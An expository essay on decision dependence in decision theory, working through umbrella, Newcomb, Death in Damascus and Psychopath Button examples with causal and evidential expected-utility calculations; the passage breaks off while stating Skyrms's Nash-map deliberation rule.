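# When the value of an option depends on how likely you think you are to choose it

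## How a self-prediction gets into a measure of value

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it doesn't know what its choices will lead to. The usual method is to score each available act and pick the one with the highest score. To score an act, the agent lists the ways things might turn out, assigns each a number for how good it would be, and averages those numbers, weighting each by how likely that outcome is.

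Some of these scores change when the agent becomes more or less confident that it will choose the act it is scoring. A person who comes to think "I'll probably do this" can find that the act now scores higher or lower, although nothing outside her mind has changed. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect in the score or a proper response to evidence, and the answer may well differ from case to case.

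### Options, states and credences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the method with the example of a walker deciding whether to take her umbrella. Her options are to take it or leave it at home. The states, which are ways the world may be that her present choice does not cause, are rain and no rain. She has a credence in each state, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Here her credence is 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0.

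Taking the umbrella gives her 5 in any weather. Leaving it gives her an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. These averages are called expected utilities, where an outcome's utility is a number that represents how much she prefers it. The scale is arbitrary, so she could double every number, or add seven to all of them, without changing which option is best.

The sum is easy because her choice has no bearing on the weather. It gets harder when acts and states are correlated. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who draws up a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass", sees that in either column she would have more fun not studying, and concludes that she shouldn't study. This is a mistake because she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't, so she can't use the same probability of passing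 for both rows. If she studies, passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −8. If she doesn't, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2. Studying therefore scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

That repair uses the probability of each result given the act. Everyone agrees about the student's case, because studying causes passing. People disagree about cases where an act is a sign of some state but doesn't cause it.

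### News value and causal utility

Suppose A is an option and K a state. The news value of A is

V(A) = the sum, over every state K, of P(K|A) × the value of A in K.

P(K|A) is the agent's credence in K given that she chooses A, so V(A) is how good she would expect things to be if she learned only that she had chosen A. Evidential decision theorists rank options by V(A). Their founding figure, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, saw no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as a news item, since "you make the news".

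Causal utility differs in one term:

U(A) = the sum, over every state K, of P(K) × the value of A in K.

To calculate U, the agent weights the states by her present credences, whichever option she is evaluating. Causal decision theorists rank options by U. The letters U and V come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who separated the two quantities in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes V as a measure of auspiciousness and U as a measure of efficacy.

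Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the contrast between learning that something is true and making it true. Learning that you own a Rolex rather than a Timex is evidence that you are rich, since mostly rich people buy Rolexes. But buying a Rolex makes you poorer by its price. So someone who wants to be rich should be glad to learn that she owns one, but she shouldn't buy one.

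U accounts for what an act causes through "the value of A in K", even though P(K) doesn't mention the act. Gallow shows this in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* by splitting the news value into two parts. The first, P(K|A), reflects what the act indicates about matters it cannot influence. The second, the probability of each later result given both K and A, reflects what the act brings about. Causal decision theorists change only the first part, replacing P(K|A) with P(K).

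This works only if the agent can't influence the states, and the student can influence whether she passes. The philosopher David Lewis therefore used states he called dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend on what she does now. (The definition of V needs no such restriction, because it gives the same answer however one divides up the possibilities, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.) For the student, the dependency hypotheses include that she would pass either way, that she would pass only if she studied, and that she would fail either way. Credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in these hypotheses fit her figures. Studying then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and idling scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, the same as before. V and U agree here because her choice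 gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

### Where the self-prediction comes in

Now suppose the walker half-hears a radio forecast every morning. She never remembers it, but it still influences her, so she tends to take the umbrella on days when rain is coming. Taking the umbrella still has no effect on the weather, but her credence in rain is 0.8 given that she takes it and 0.3 given that she leaves it.

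How confident should she be that it will rain? That depends on how likely she thinks she is to take the umbrella. Write t for that credence. It is an act credence, a credence about which option she will choose, or in plainer words a self-prediction. Then

P(rain) = 0.8 × t + 0.3 × (1 − t) = 0.3 + 0.5t.

This is just the rule of total probability. Since she will choose exactly one option, her credence in any state K has to equal the sum, over all her options B, of P(K|B) × P(B). And P(K) is the weight that U puts on the states. Leaving the umbrella is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so

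U(leave) = 10 × (1 − P(rain)) = 7 − 5t,

while U(take) stays at 5. Her self-prediction has got into the score.

| Credence that she will take it (t) | P(rain) | U(take) | U(leave) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |

Setting t = 0.6 gives the original example, in which taking the umbrella beats leaving it by 5 to 4. If she starts out thinking she is unlikely to take it, leaving it comes out ahead.

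The news values don't change with t. V(leave) is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and V(take) is 5 whatever she expects to do, because each is conditional on one act and so uses only the 0.3 or only the 0.8. This assumes that those conditional credences stay fixed as t changes. Fusco names the standard rule for such shifts, Jeffrey conditionalization, on which the agent changes her credences in the acts, keeps her credences in everything else given each act, and calculates the rest from those.

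Gallow gives an identity that makes the relation between the scores easier to see. Write U_B(A) for the causal utility A would have if the agent were certain of choosing B. Then U(A) is the average of U_B(A) over all options B, weighted by her act credences. For the walker, leaving the umbrella scores 2 if she is certain to take it and 7 if she is certain to leave it, so its average score is 2t + 7(1 − t), which is 7 − 5t, as before. The news value of A is U_A(A), the score A has when the agent is certain of choosing it. An evidential decision theorist therefore compares the score for leaving in the top row of the table (7) with the score for taking in the bottom row (5). A causal decision theorist compares the two scores in the row that matches the walker's current credences.

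If the 0.8 and the 0.3 were equal, t would cancel and the dependence would vanish, which is why the plain umbrella story gave no hint of it. It needs a correlation between choices and states that the choices don't cause. It also needs the agent to have act credences in the first place, and some philosophers, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi among them, hold that a person in the middle of deciding should have none. (News value is not safe from that objection either, since the usual definition of P(K|A) divides by P(A).)

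This phenomenon is usually called decision dependence. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, reserve the term for cases in which what you ought to do depends on what you believe you will do. Fusco applies it to any case in which an option's score varies with how likely the agent thinks they are to choose each option. The wider sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether the variation affects what you ought to do.

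### Goodhart's law as an analogy

People can sometimes change a measure without changing what it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Suppose a government wants fewer births. It notices that births go with marriages and marriages with rings, so it restricts the sale of rings. Ring sales fall, but couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the birth rate stays the same. Others have since generalized Goodhart's remark into a law that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to track once it becomes the target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) takes the law to cover several distinct ways in which optimizing a metric stops helping or starts to do harm.

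Something like this could happen to the walker if she would rather not carry the umbrella. She talks herself into being nearly sure that she will leave it, so t falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The score for leaving it rises from 4 to 6.5, above the 5 for taking it, though the weather has not changed. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, because the change in her self-prediction moves the score without changing how well the option would turn out, which is what the score is supposed to track.

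The link to Goodhart is only an analogy. Decision theorists mostly discuss these cases as decision dependence and instability, and seldom mention Goodhart, whose remark was about economic policy rather than one person's calculations. The analogy is also loose because ring sales were only a proxy for births, while U is supposed to be the agent's best present estimate, and a good estimate should change when evidence comes in. If the walker notices her hand going to the umbrella stand, she has learned something about this morning's forecast, and U would be a worse estimate if it didn't change. So the fact that U changes with a self-prediction doesn't by itself show that U is flawed, because that depends on the kind of change.

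### Three questions to put to every case

The dependence may change the ranking of the options or only their scores. With two options, U(A) − U(B) is a straight line in the act credence, and the ranking changes only if that line crosses zero at a credence between 0 and 1. The walker's line is 5 − (7 − 5t) = 5t − 2, which crosses zero at t = 0.4. In Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, the scores change with the act credence but the line never crosses zero. An agent who only wants to know which option to take can ignore this change. She might still care if she were deciding what to pay for the chance to choose, because then the level of the scores matters as well as their order.

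If an agent can't deliberately change her self-prediction, its effect on an option's value may be odd, but she can't exploit it. Gallow thinks she often can change it, and by legitimate means. Forming an intention to do something is good evidence that you will do it, so an agent can create evidence for a self-prediction by making up her mind. The philosopher James Joyce goes further and holds that a rational agent can readjust the probabilities of her own acts "at will" while deliberating.

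Someone who can change her self-prediction should not necessarily change her state credences to match. The walker's 0.8 and 0.3 come from the radio's effect on her. If she leaves the umbrella because of a resolution unrelated to the radio, her leaving it is no longer a sign of a dry forecast, and she shouldn't use the 0.3. The trick in the last section works only if she ignores where her numbers came from. This is presumably why so many examples in the literature involve a predictor. If a predictor can foresee your resolutions as well as your habits, the correlation holds however you come to your choice.

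A self-prediction can change an option's real payoff as well as the estimate of it. In the original example, the walker's self-prediction doesn't affect whether it rains or what getting wet or staying dry is worth to her. But suppose that, having set her heart on walking with free hands, she now minds the umbrella more, so that staying dry with it is worth 3 to her instead of 5. The self-prediction then affects U through the value of A in K, not through P(K). If the score for taking the umbrella drops from 5 to 3 for this reason, taking it really has become worse for her, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply to that part of the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Anna Kusser and Wolfgang Spohn with a related observation, that a decision can become unstable because carrying out an option changes the utilities of the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

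## Newcomb's Problem, where the scores move and the ranking stays

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's Problem to decision theorists in 1969, and they have disagreed about it ever since. Gallow sets it on a television game show. Behind door 1 there is either $1,000,000 or nothing, and behind door 2 there is $10,000. The contestant is playing for charity and may open door 1 alone or both doors. Before filming, the producers ran AI bots over her social media accounts to predict her choice. They put the million behind door 1 if the bots predicted that she would open only that door, and nothing there if the bots predicted that she would open both. The bots are right 51% of the time whichever choice a contestant makes, and she knows all this.

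Let b be her credence that she will open both doors. Then

P(million) = 0.49b + 0.51(1 − b) = 0.51 − 0.02b,

and multiplying by the prize gives

U(one) = 510,000 − 20,000b
U(both) = 520,000 − 20,000b.

| Credence that she will open both (b) | P(million) | U(one) | U(both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 510,000 | 520,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 510,000 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 490,000 | 500,000 |

Both scores fall as she grows surer that she will open both doors, but the gap between them stays at $10,000, because the second door adds $10,000 whether or not the million is there. A causal decision theorist therefore opens both doors whatever she predicts about herself. More reliable bots would make the scores fall much further but would not change the gap. At 90% reliability, U(both) falls from $910,000 when b is 0 to $110,000 when b is 1, and U(one) is always $10,000 lower.

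So a contestant who talks herself into expecting to open one door raises her scores but gains nothing. She could still hurt herself if she used the level of a score to make some other decision. Suppose that, in the 51% version, someone offers her $510,000 for her place on the show. If she expects to open one door but plans to open both, she values her place at $520,000 and turns the offer down. But her plan contradicts her prediction. Once she correctly expects to open both doors, b is 1, the place is worth $500,000 to her, and she should sell.

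The news values are

V(one) = 0.51 × 1,000,000 = 510,000
V(both) = 0.49 × 1,010,000 + 0.51 × 10,000 = 500,000,

so an evidential decision theorist opens only door 1. As with the umbrella, she is comparing scores from the top and bottom rows of the table. It doesn't take much of a predictor to produce this disagreement: with these prizes, anything above 50.5% reliability is enough.

### Two boxes with the same money in them

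The gap can also be zero. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, describes a choice between two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which contain exactly the same amount as each other. A very reliable predictor made a forecast yesterday. If the forecast was that you would take Lefty, both boxes contain $100, and if it was that you would take Righty, both contain $10. Treat the forecast as certain to be right, and your credence that the boxes hold $100 is just your credence that you will take Lefty. Hence

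U(Lefty) = U(Righty) = 100 × P(Lefty) + 10 × P(Righty).

If you think it 20% likely that you will take Lefty, both boxes score 28. At 90%, both score 91. A causal decision theorist has no reason to prefer either box at any probability. The news values are 100 for Lefty and 10 for Righty, so an evidential decision theorist has to take Lefty.

Gallow tries to explain why Lefty looks like the better choice. As you waver, your credence that there is $100 in front of you rises and falls with your inclination, so it feels as if the money does too. But you control only your credence, not the money, which is all you care about. He calls the feeling an "agential illusion", and suggests getting rid of it by imagining that a friend is choosing and that you have looked inside the boxes. Whatever you saw there, you would have no reason to hope that your friend took one box rather than the other. A causal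 decision theorist can still agree that finding yourself taking Lefty is wonderful news, and even that you should take Lefty if your goal is to feel glad before you open the box.

This is close to the pattern in Goodhart's law, since you use your credence in the $100 to measure how much money there is, and you can raise that credence by taking Lefty. But U, the score that changes with your self-prediction, changes equally for both boxes, so it gives you no incentive to raise your credence. The incentive comes from V, which doesn't depend on your self-prediction. An evidentialist can reply that taking Lefty costs nothing, and that people who take Lefty do find $100. In Newcomb's Problem she has to give up $10,000, so her opponents focus their objection on that case.

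### The charge of managing the news

The best-known statement of the charge is in Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), where he wrote that the noncausal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The contestant who leaves door 2 shut gives up $10,000 for good news about door 1, over which she has no control.

Evidentialists reply by pointing to the winnings. Over many episodes, contestants who open one door win $510,000 on average, and those who open both win $500,000. If the bots are 90% reliable, the averages are $900,000 and $110,000. Weatherson (2024) sets out the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's version of this argument in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*. They argue that everyone can see in advance that opening one door does better on average, so causal decision theorists are committed to an option that foreseeably does worse.

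Lewis defended two-boxing in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* by replying that two-boxers never had any choice about the million. It wasn't there when they chose, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Isaacs and Levinstein make the same reply by comparing contestants who have the same thing behind door 1. Whether that is the million or nothing, those who open both doors leave with $10,000 more than those who open just one.

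Lewis didn't expect this to convert anyone, because a predictor can't play the same trick on evidentialists if he announces the rule in advance. Suppose he says he will leave a million only for people he expects to choose the option with the lower news value. If that option is opening one door, then opening one door almost guarantees a million, which gives it the higher news value after all. The same thing happens if the option is opening both. So an evidentialist needn't accept that a predictor can enrich people for being irrational in her sense of the word, unless he takes them by surprise. Lewis concluded that the argument about riches was a standoff.

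Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the standoff to a disagreement about what is being tested. Opening the second door always brings in more if you test acts and hold the prediction fixed. But if you test ways of deciding and let the predictor respond to them, people whose way of deciding leads them to open only one door tend to get the million. Greene has some sympathy with the second test but doesn't think evidentialists pass it. If the contestant sees what is behind door 1 before she chooses, she can learn nothing more about the million from her choice, so an evidentialist takes whatever is behind both doors. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left her only the small prize.

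Weatherson has a game in which evidentialists do worse without seeing the prize. A player watches a fair coin land and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin but has reliably predicted the player's plan, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin fell. On heads, Up is better for the player whatever the demon guesses. On tails, her average payoffs are these:

| | Demon predicted Up on tails | Demon predicted Down on tails |
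|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidentialist compares 34 with 44, the two payoffs she would get if the demon has predicted her correctly, and plays Down. Her announcement then always reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, for an average of 42. A follower of the causal theory that Gallow proposes in place of the orthodox one would always announce Up, which leaves the demon guessing at random. She gets 400 when he guesses wrong on heads, and she averages 127 overall.

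Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use average winnings as their argument, not that evidential decision theory is false. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, the evidentialist would come out ahead, yet that payoff has no bearing on what anyone should do on tails, the only case where the two players differ. I think he is right, but his conclusion doesn't affect the charge about the news.

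### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists think they too should open both doors. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a predictor can foresee a rational person's choice only through the beliefs and desires that produce it. If the contestant can tell by introspection which way she leans (her "tickle"), she already has all the evidence about the million that her choice could give her. P(million | one) and P(million | both) are then equal, so V(both) is $10,000 higher than V(one). The scores in the table would also no longer change with b, because b affects them only through the difference between those two credences.

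Gallow gives three reasons why this won't always work. The contestant may be unable to introspect her own beliefs and desires. She may know them without knowing how they will lead her to choose. And she may choose without reflecting at all, so that she has no tickle to consult. Even then, we can still ask which choice is rational according to evidential decision theory.

Contestants who do reflect also face a difficulty. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains it using Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation as a gradual process. At each moment, the contestant becomes more confident that she will choose whichever option currently has the higher news value. As she approaches certainty either way, she learns more about her own mind, and the difference between the two conditional credences shrinks towards zero.

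With Gallow's prizes, opening one door has the higher news value as long as that difference exceeds 0.01, because she would give up $10,000, which is 0.01 × $1,000,000. Suppose she starts out undecided, with a difference of 0.02. As she leans towards one door, the difference shrinks. When it reaches 0.01, the news values are equal and she stops, so she never gets as far as opening both. Huttegger constructs other models of deliberation in which she does open both, but he accepts that the two theories still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

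### Paying for better news

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) accept Lewis's charge but deny that Newcomb's Problem proves it. Functional decision theorists also open one door. They consider what would follow if their decision procedure gave one answer rather than another, and they think the prediction depends on that procedure. Their reasoning doesn't depend on the value of good news.

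Their own example needs no predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin in private and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes in his cell. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with 90% probability and otherwise green, and these probabilities are reversed if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later flash is red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain he will make the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

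If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he pays, he has reason to think that he also pays in the other round, so he may have rigged the flash he sees, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. How much weaker depends on disputed questions about how to reason when you don't know what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid most of these questions by making one flash bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. In that version, paying lowers his credence in torture to about 0.867. That reduction is easily worth a dollar to someone who dreads torture, so an evidentialist pays. But the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

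Neither earlier reply helps here. Payers aren't richer than anyone else, and John's evidence comes from what he actually does, so no prior inclination can replace it. Ahmed objects that a real ostrich would take a pill to make himself believe that all was well, and evidential decision theory doesn't recommend taking it. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and decline to argue over the word "ostrich". Their example seems better for this purpose than Newcomb's Problem, because John's payment buys only a change in his own credence.

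### People who think an AI has predicted them

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave participants a small-stakes version of Newcomb's Problem. Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The experimenters told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, that Box B held $3 if it had predicted they would take B alone, and that nothing they did now could change the contents. The experimenters didn't say how accurate the AI was, and it actually made no predictions. The four preregistered studies had 1,305 participants in total.

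In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were 45% for an AI they hadn't interacted with, 42% for one they had chatted with beforehand, and 15.3% for a random generator. Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado found that the AI condition multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. They estimated the loss in earnings at 10.7% to 42.9%. The range is wide because a forgone dollar is a quarter of the $4 available if the AI always predicts one box, but all of the $1 available if it always predicts two.

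Predictions by human experts had the effect too. A third study gave 303 people three everyday stories, including one about whether to decline a job interview because another firm had predicted whether they would look elsewhere. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with a prediction by an AI and 36.6% with one by a human expert. In the last study, 201 people played five rounds with feedback. Among those whose AI always predicted two boxes, the share taking one fell over time but was still 30.6% in the final round.

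Naito and Shirado interpret this as a shift from causal towards evidential reasoning. In the second study, a model mixing the two fitted the choices slightly better than a purely evidential model and clearly better than a purely causal one. But by their own formula, taking one box has the higher news value only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the AI groups put its accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who took one box gave much the same estimates as those who took both. At 62%, taking one box has a news value of 0.62 × 3 = $1.86 and taking both has a news value of 1 + 0.38 × 3 = $2.14, so an evidentialist with the average belief should have taken both. Some participants wrote that they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would expect, which is a different kind of reasoning. The experiments are good evidence that a supposed prediction changes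 how people choose, but weaker evidence that they choose by news value.

### Jeffrey's zero point

News values can be made to depend on a self-prediction too, by a choice of scale. Jeffrey gave the value zero to the tautology, a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "either I will do A or I won't". Learning it is no news at all, so zero is a natural value for it. Let p be the agent's credence that she will do A. The value of the tautology is the average of the values of A and not-A, weighted by her credences in them, so

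p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(not A) = 0.

Suppose A is better than not-A by a fixed 10 units. Solving the two equations gives V(A) = 10(1 − p) and V(not-A) = −10p.

| Credence in A (p) | V(A) | V(not A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | −1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 10 |

As an agent becomes certain that she will do A, the desirability of A tends to zero. Bradley and Stefánsson find this intuitive in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, it is hardly news that you will, but it would be terrible news that you won't. The agent could make A look more desirable by doubting that she will do it, but this wouldn't favour A over not-A, because the desirability of not-A would rise by exactly as much.

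The shift does matter to one of Lewis's arguments against the "desire as belief" thesis, on which a rational person desires A exactly as much as she believes that A is good. If G is the proposition that A is good, the thesis is that V(A) = P(G). Lewis also assumed Invariance, the principle that V(A) stays the same when she learns that A is true. If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, then P(G) = P(G|A), so A and G are independent.

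But ordinary learning can destroy independence. Suppose A and G are independent and she gives each a credence of 0.5. She then learns that at least one of them is true, which rules out a quarter of the possibilities. P(G) rises to 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, while P(G|A) is still one-half. So she can't both keep to the thesis and revise her beliefs in the standard way.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Invariance is false in the theory Lewis was using. With Jeffrey's choice of zero, learning A changes V(A) to zero, whatever it was before. Lewis had defended Invariance by saying that a completely specific possibility includes the facts about what is good, so a change in the agent's opinions about goodness can't alter its value. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this defense requires propositions that are about their own goodness, and that a supporter of the thesis needn't accept such propositions.

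They reject the simplest form of the thesis anyway, for another reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and saving both is about twice as desirable as saving her alone. The thesis then implies that your credence that it would be good to save both is nearly 2.

Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, thinks there is nothing to settle about Invariance. V(A) stays the same when the agent learns A if we hold fixed the values of completely specific possibilities, but changes if we hold the tautology at zero. He compares the choice to that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves say that only the numbers vary, not the underlying ranking of worlds. If so, the failure of Invariance on Jeffrey's scale probably isn't enough to defeat Lewis, who could restate his argument on the other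 scale. The simple thesis even seems to favour that other scale, because it fixes the bottom at what is certainly bad and the top at what is certainly good, and neither point moves when the agent learns what she will do.

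## Death in Damascus, where leaning towards an option counts against it

Gibbard and Harper brought an old story into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers, and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces versions of the tale back to the ninth century.

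Gibbard and Harper made this a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The man knows he will die if and only if the book lists the city he will be in. If he expects to be in Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, which is a reason to stay in Damascus. But once he expects to stay, he has equally strong evidence that it lists Damascus.

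In Newcomb's Problem, the contestant's leanings did not change how the options ranked. Death in Damascus is different because the choice is self-frustrating, meaning that the more confident you become that you will take one option, the higher the other scores.

### Where the ranking turns over

Gallow uses a lopsided version in which Death tends to guess Damascus. If the traveller goes to Damascus, Death is there with probability 90%. If she goes to Aleppo, Death is there with probability only 60%. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and she cares about nothing else. Let a be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Then

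P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.6a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.5a.

She survives if she and Death are in different cities, so

U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.5a) = 9 − 5a
U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.5a) = 1 + 5a.

| Credence that she will go to Aleppo (a) | P(Death in Aleppo) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 4 | 6 |

The difference between the scores is 8 − 10a, which crosses zero at a = 0.8. Below that she should go to Aleppo and above it she should stay, according to causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist has no such trouble. She compares V(Aleppo), which is 4, with V(Damascus), which is 1, and goes to Aleppo. (In the original story, where Death is equally good at predicting either choice, the news values tie.)

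Gallow objects that the reversal is "entirely predictable". Before deciding, the traveller could work out that choosing Aleppo would be evidence that Death is there. Yet a causal decision theorist leaves this out of the calculation until she has chosen, then treats it as a reason to reconsider. Armendt replies that an adviser who wavers for no reason is different from one who updates his advice as relevant information comes in. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because this adviser knew in advance what the information would be.

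### Ratifiable options

Jeffrey proposed amending evidential decision theory with a test that might have helped. An option is ratifiable if it still scores best on the supposition that you have decided to take it. As Khan (2023) explains it in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, the agent should go by the news values she expects to have after deciding, not her current ones.

In Newcomb's Problem, this test leads evidentialists to open both doors, for much the same reason as the tickle defence does. If the decision itself has already given the contestant all her evidence about the million, only opening both doors passes the test.

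Neither city passes, because whichever one the traveller supposes she has decided on, the other scores higher. If she supposes Aleppo, Damascus scores 6 and Aleppo 4. If she supposes Damascus, Aleppo scores 9 and Damascus 1. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* raises the question of how both options can be wrong when there are only two.

Gibbard and Harper thought the instability was an oddity of the case, not a fault of the theory. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, points out that this is little help to anyone who has to decide where to go. Plommer also thinks ratifiability can't be a general requirement of rationality, since nobody can be obliged to choose a ratifiable option when there isn't one.

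A pass-or-fail test also ignores the size of each option's shortfall, which seems to matter. Aleppo falls short of its alternative by 2 and Damascus by 8, so if both options fail, Aleppo seems the better choice. Under Gallow's own theory, which leaves out act credences, she should go to Aleppo because its shortfall is smaller.

### The Psychopath Button

Death in Damascus leaves many people unsure what to do. The philosopher Andy Egan wanted cases in which people feel sure, but causal decision theory implies that they should do the opposite. In the best-known case, from 2007, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would very much rather live among them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button.

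Plommer puts numbers on this. Pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pressing is worth 0 in either case. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't. With p as his credence that he will press,

P(psychopath) = 0.05 + 0.9p
U(press) = 4.5 − 99p.

Pressing scores 4.5 if Paul is sure he won't press, so it looks like a good idea, but it scores −94.5 if he is sure he will. Pressing and not pressing tie when p, his probability of pressing, is 1/22, or about 0.045.

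Egan thinks pressing would plainly be irrational for Paul, because he confidently expects it to cause the worse outcome. *Egan and Agents* reports an informal poll in which philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly agreed. It also turns Lewis's charge about managing the news against causal decision theory. If Paul presses because he is currently confident of his own sanity, he ignores the evidence that pressing would give him about its effects. His news is about whether his own act will kill him, whereas the news in Newcomb's Problem was about money whose presence the contestant could not affect.

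In Egan's other well-known example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she will shoot. But she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so that most people who shoot miss. Shooting looks better on her initial credences, but Egan again thinks it would be irrational.

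In what he calls the Simple Response, Armendt argues that Egan has mixed up two moments. Shooting scores best on Mary's first credences, when she thinks she has no lesion. By the time she confidently expects to miss, her credences have changed, and on the new ones causal decision theory recommends holding her fire. Armendt suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping deliberation after one step. If Mary took another step, she would notice that people who hold their fire probably have no lesion, and shooting would look good again. He also mentions a different diagnosis from Joyce, who thinks framing and loss aversion may contribute to the intuition.

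Cantwell, in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, makes a related objection, that the theory's verdict is for one description of the case and Egan rejects that verdict using another, inconsistent description. Cantwell still sees a problem, because to decide is to form an intention, and a causal decision theorist can form one that looks wrong as soon as she has it. *Intentions and instability* starts from a similar point but argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are themselves intentions. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, thinks that if Newcomb's Problem hasn't already refuted causal decision theory, Egan's cases won't either.

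Ahmed later argued that causal decision theorists are committed to pressing the button. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, sets out the argument with two buttons, where button A is Egan's. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it is no evidence that you are one, and you pay a small fee to press it. Everyone agrees that pressing B is better than doing nothing. Pressing A is better than pressing B whether or not you are a psychopath, because you avoid the fee. So pressing A should also be better than doing nothing, and those are Paul's two options.

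Schwarz replies that A doesn't have the same value in both choices. In his example, pressing A is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and pressing B is worth one unit less in each case. A causal decision theorist choosing between A and B will expect to press A, conclude that she is a psychopath, and expect −90. If she is choosing between A and doing nothing, she should end up only 10% inclined to press. She is then 10% confident that she is a psychopath, and the expected value of A is 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. The chain from A to B to nothing holds only if her credences stay the same when the options change, but her credence that she will take an option should depend on what the other options are.

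### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Schwarz's 10% comes from a version of causal decision theory that Skyrms worked out in detail and that Frank Arntzenius and Joyce have each adapted. The traveller starts with some act credences and uses them to calculate both options' scores. She treats the average of the scores, weighted by her act credences, as the value of her current state of indecision. Then she raises her credence that she will choose whichever option scores above the average, adjusts her credences about Death to match, and recalculates. She keeps the 90% and the 60% fixed throughout, and stops when neither option scores above the average.

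That leaves open how far she should move at each step. One of Skyrms's rules is the Nash map, named after the mathematician John Nash, who used it to prove that games have equilibria. Call the amount by which an option beats the average its excess, and count it as zero if the option doesn't beat the average. With a caution constant c, the rule is

new a = (c × a + excess of Aleppo) / (c + sum of both excesses).

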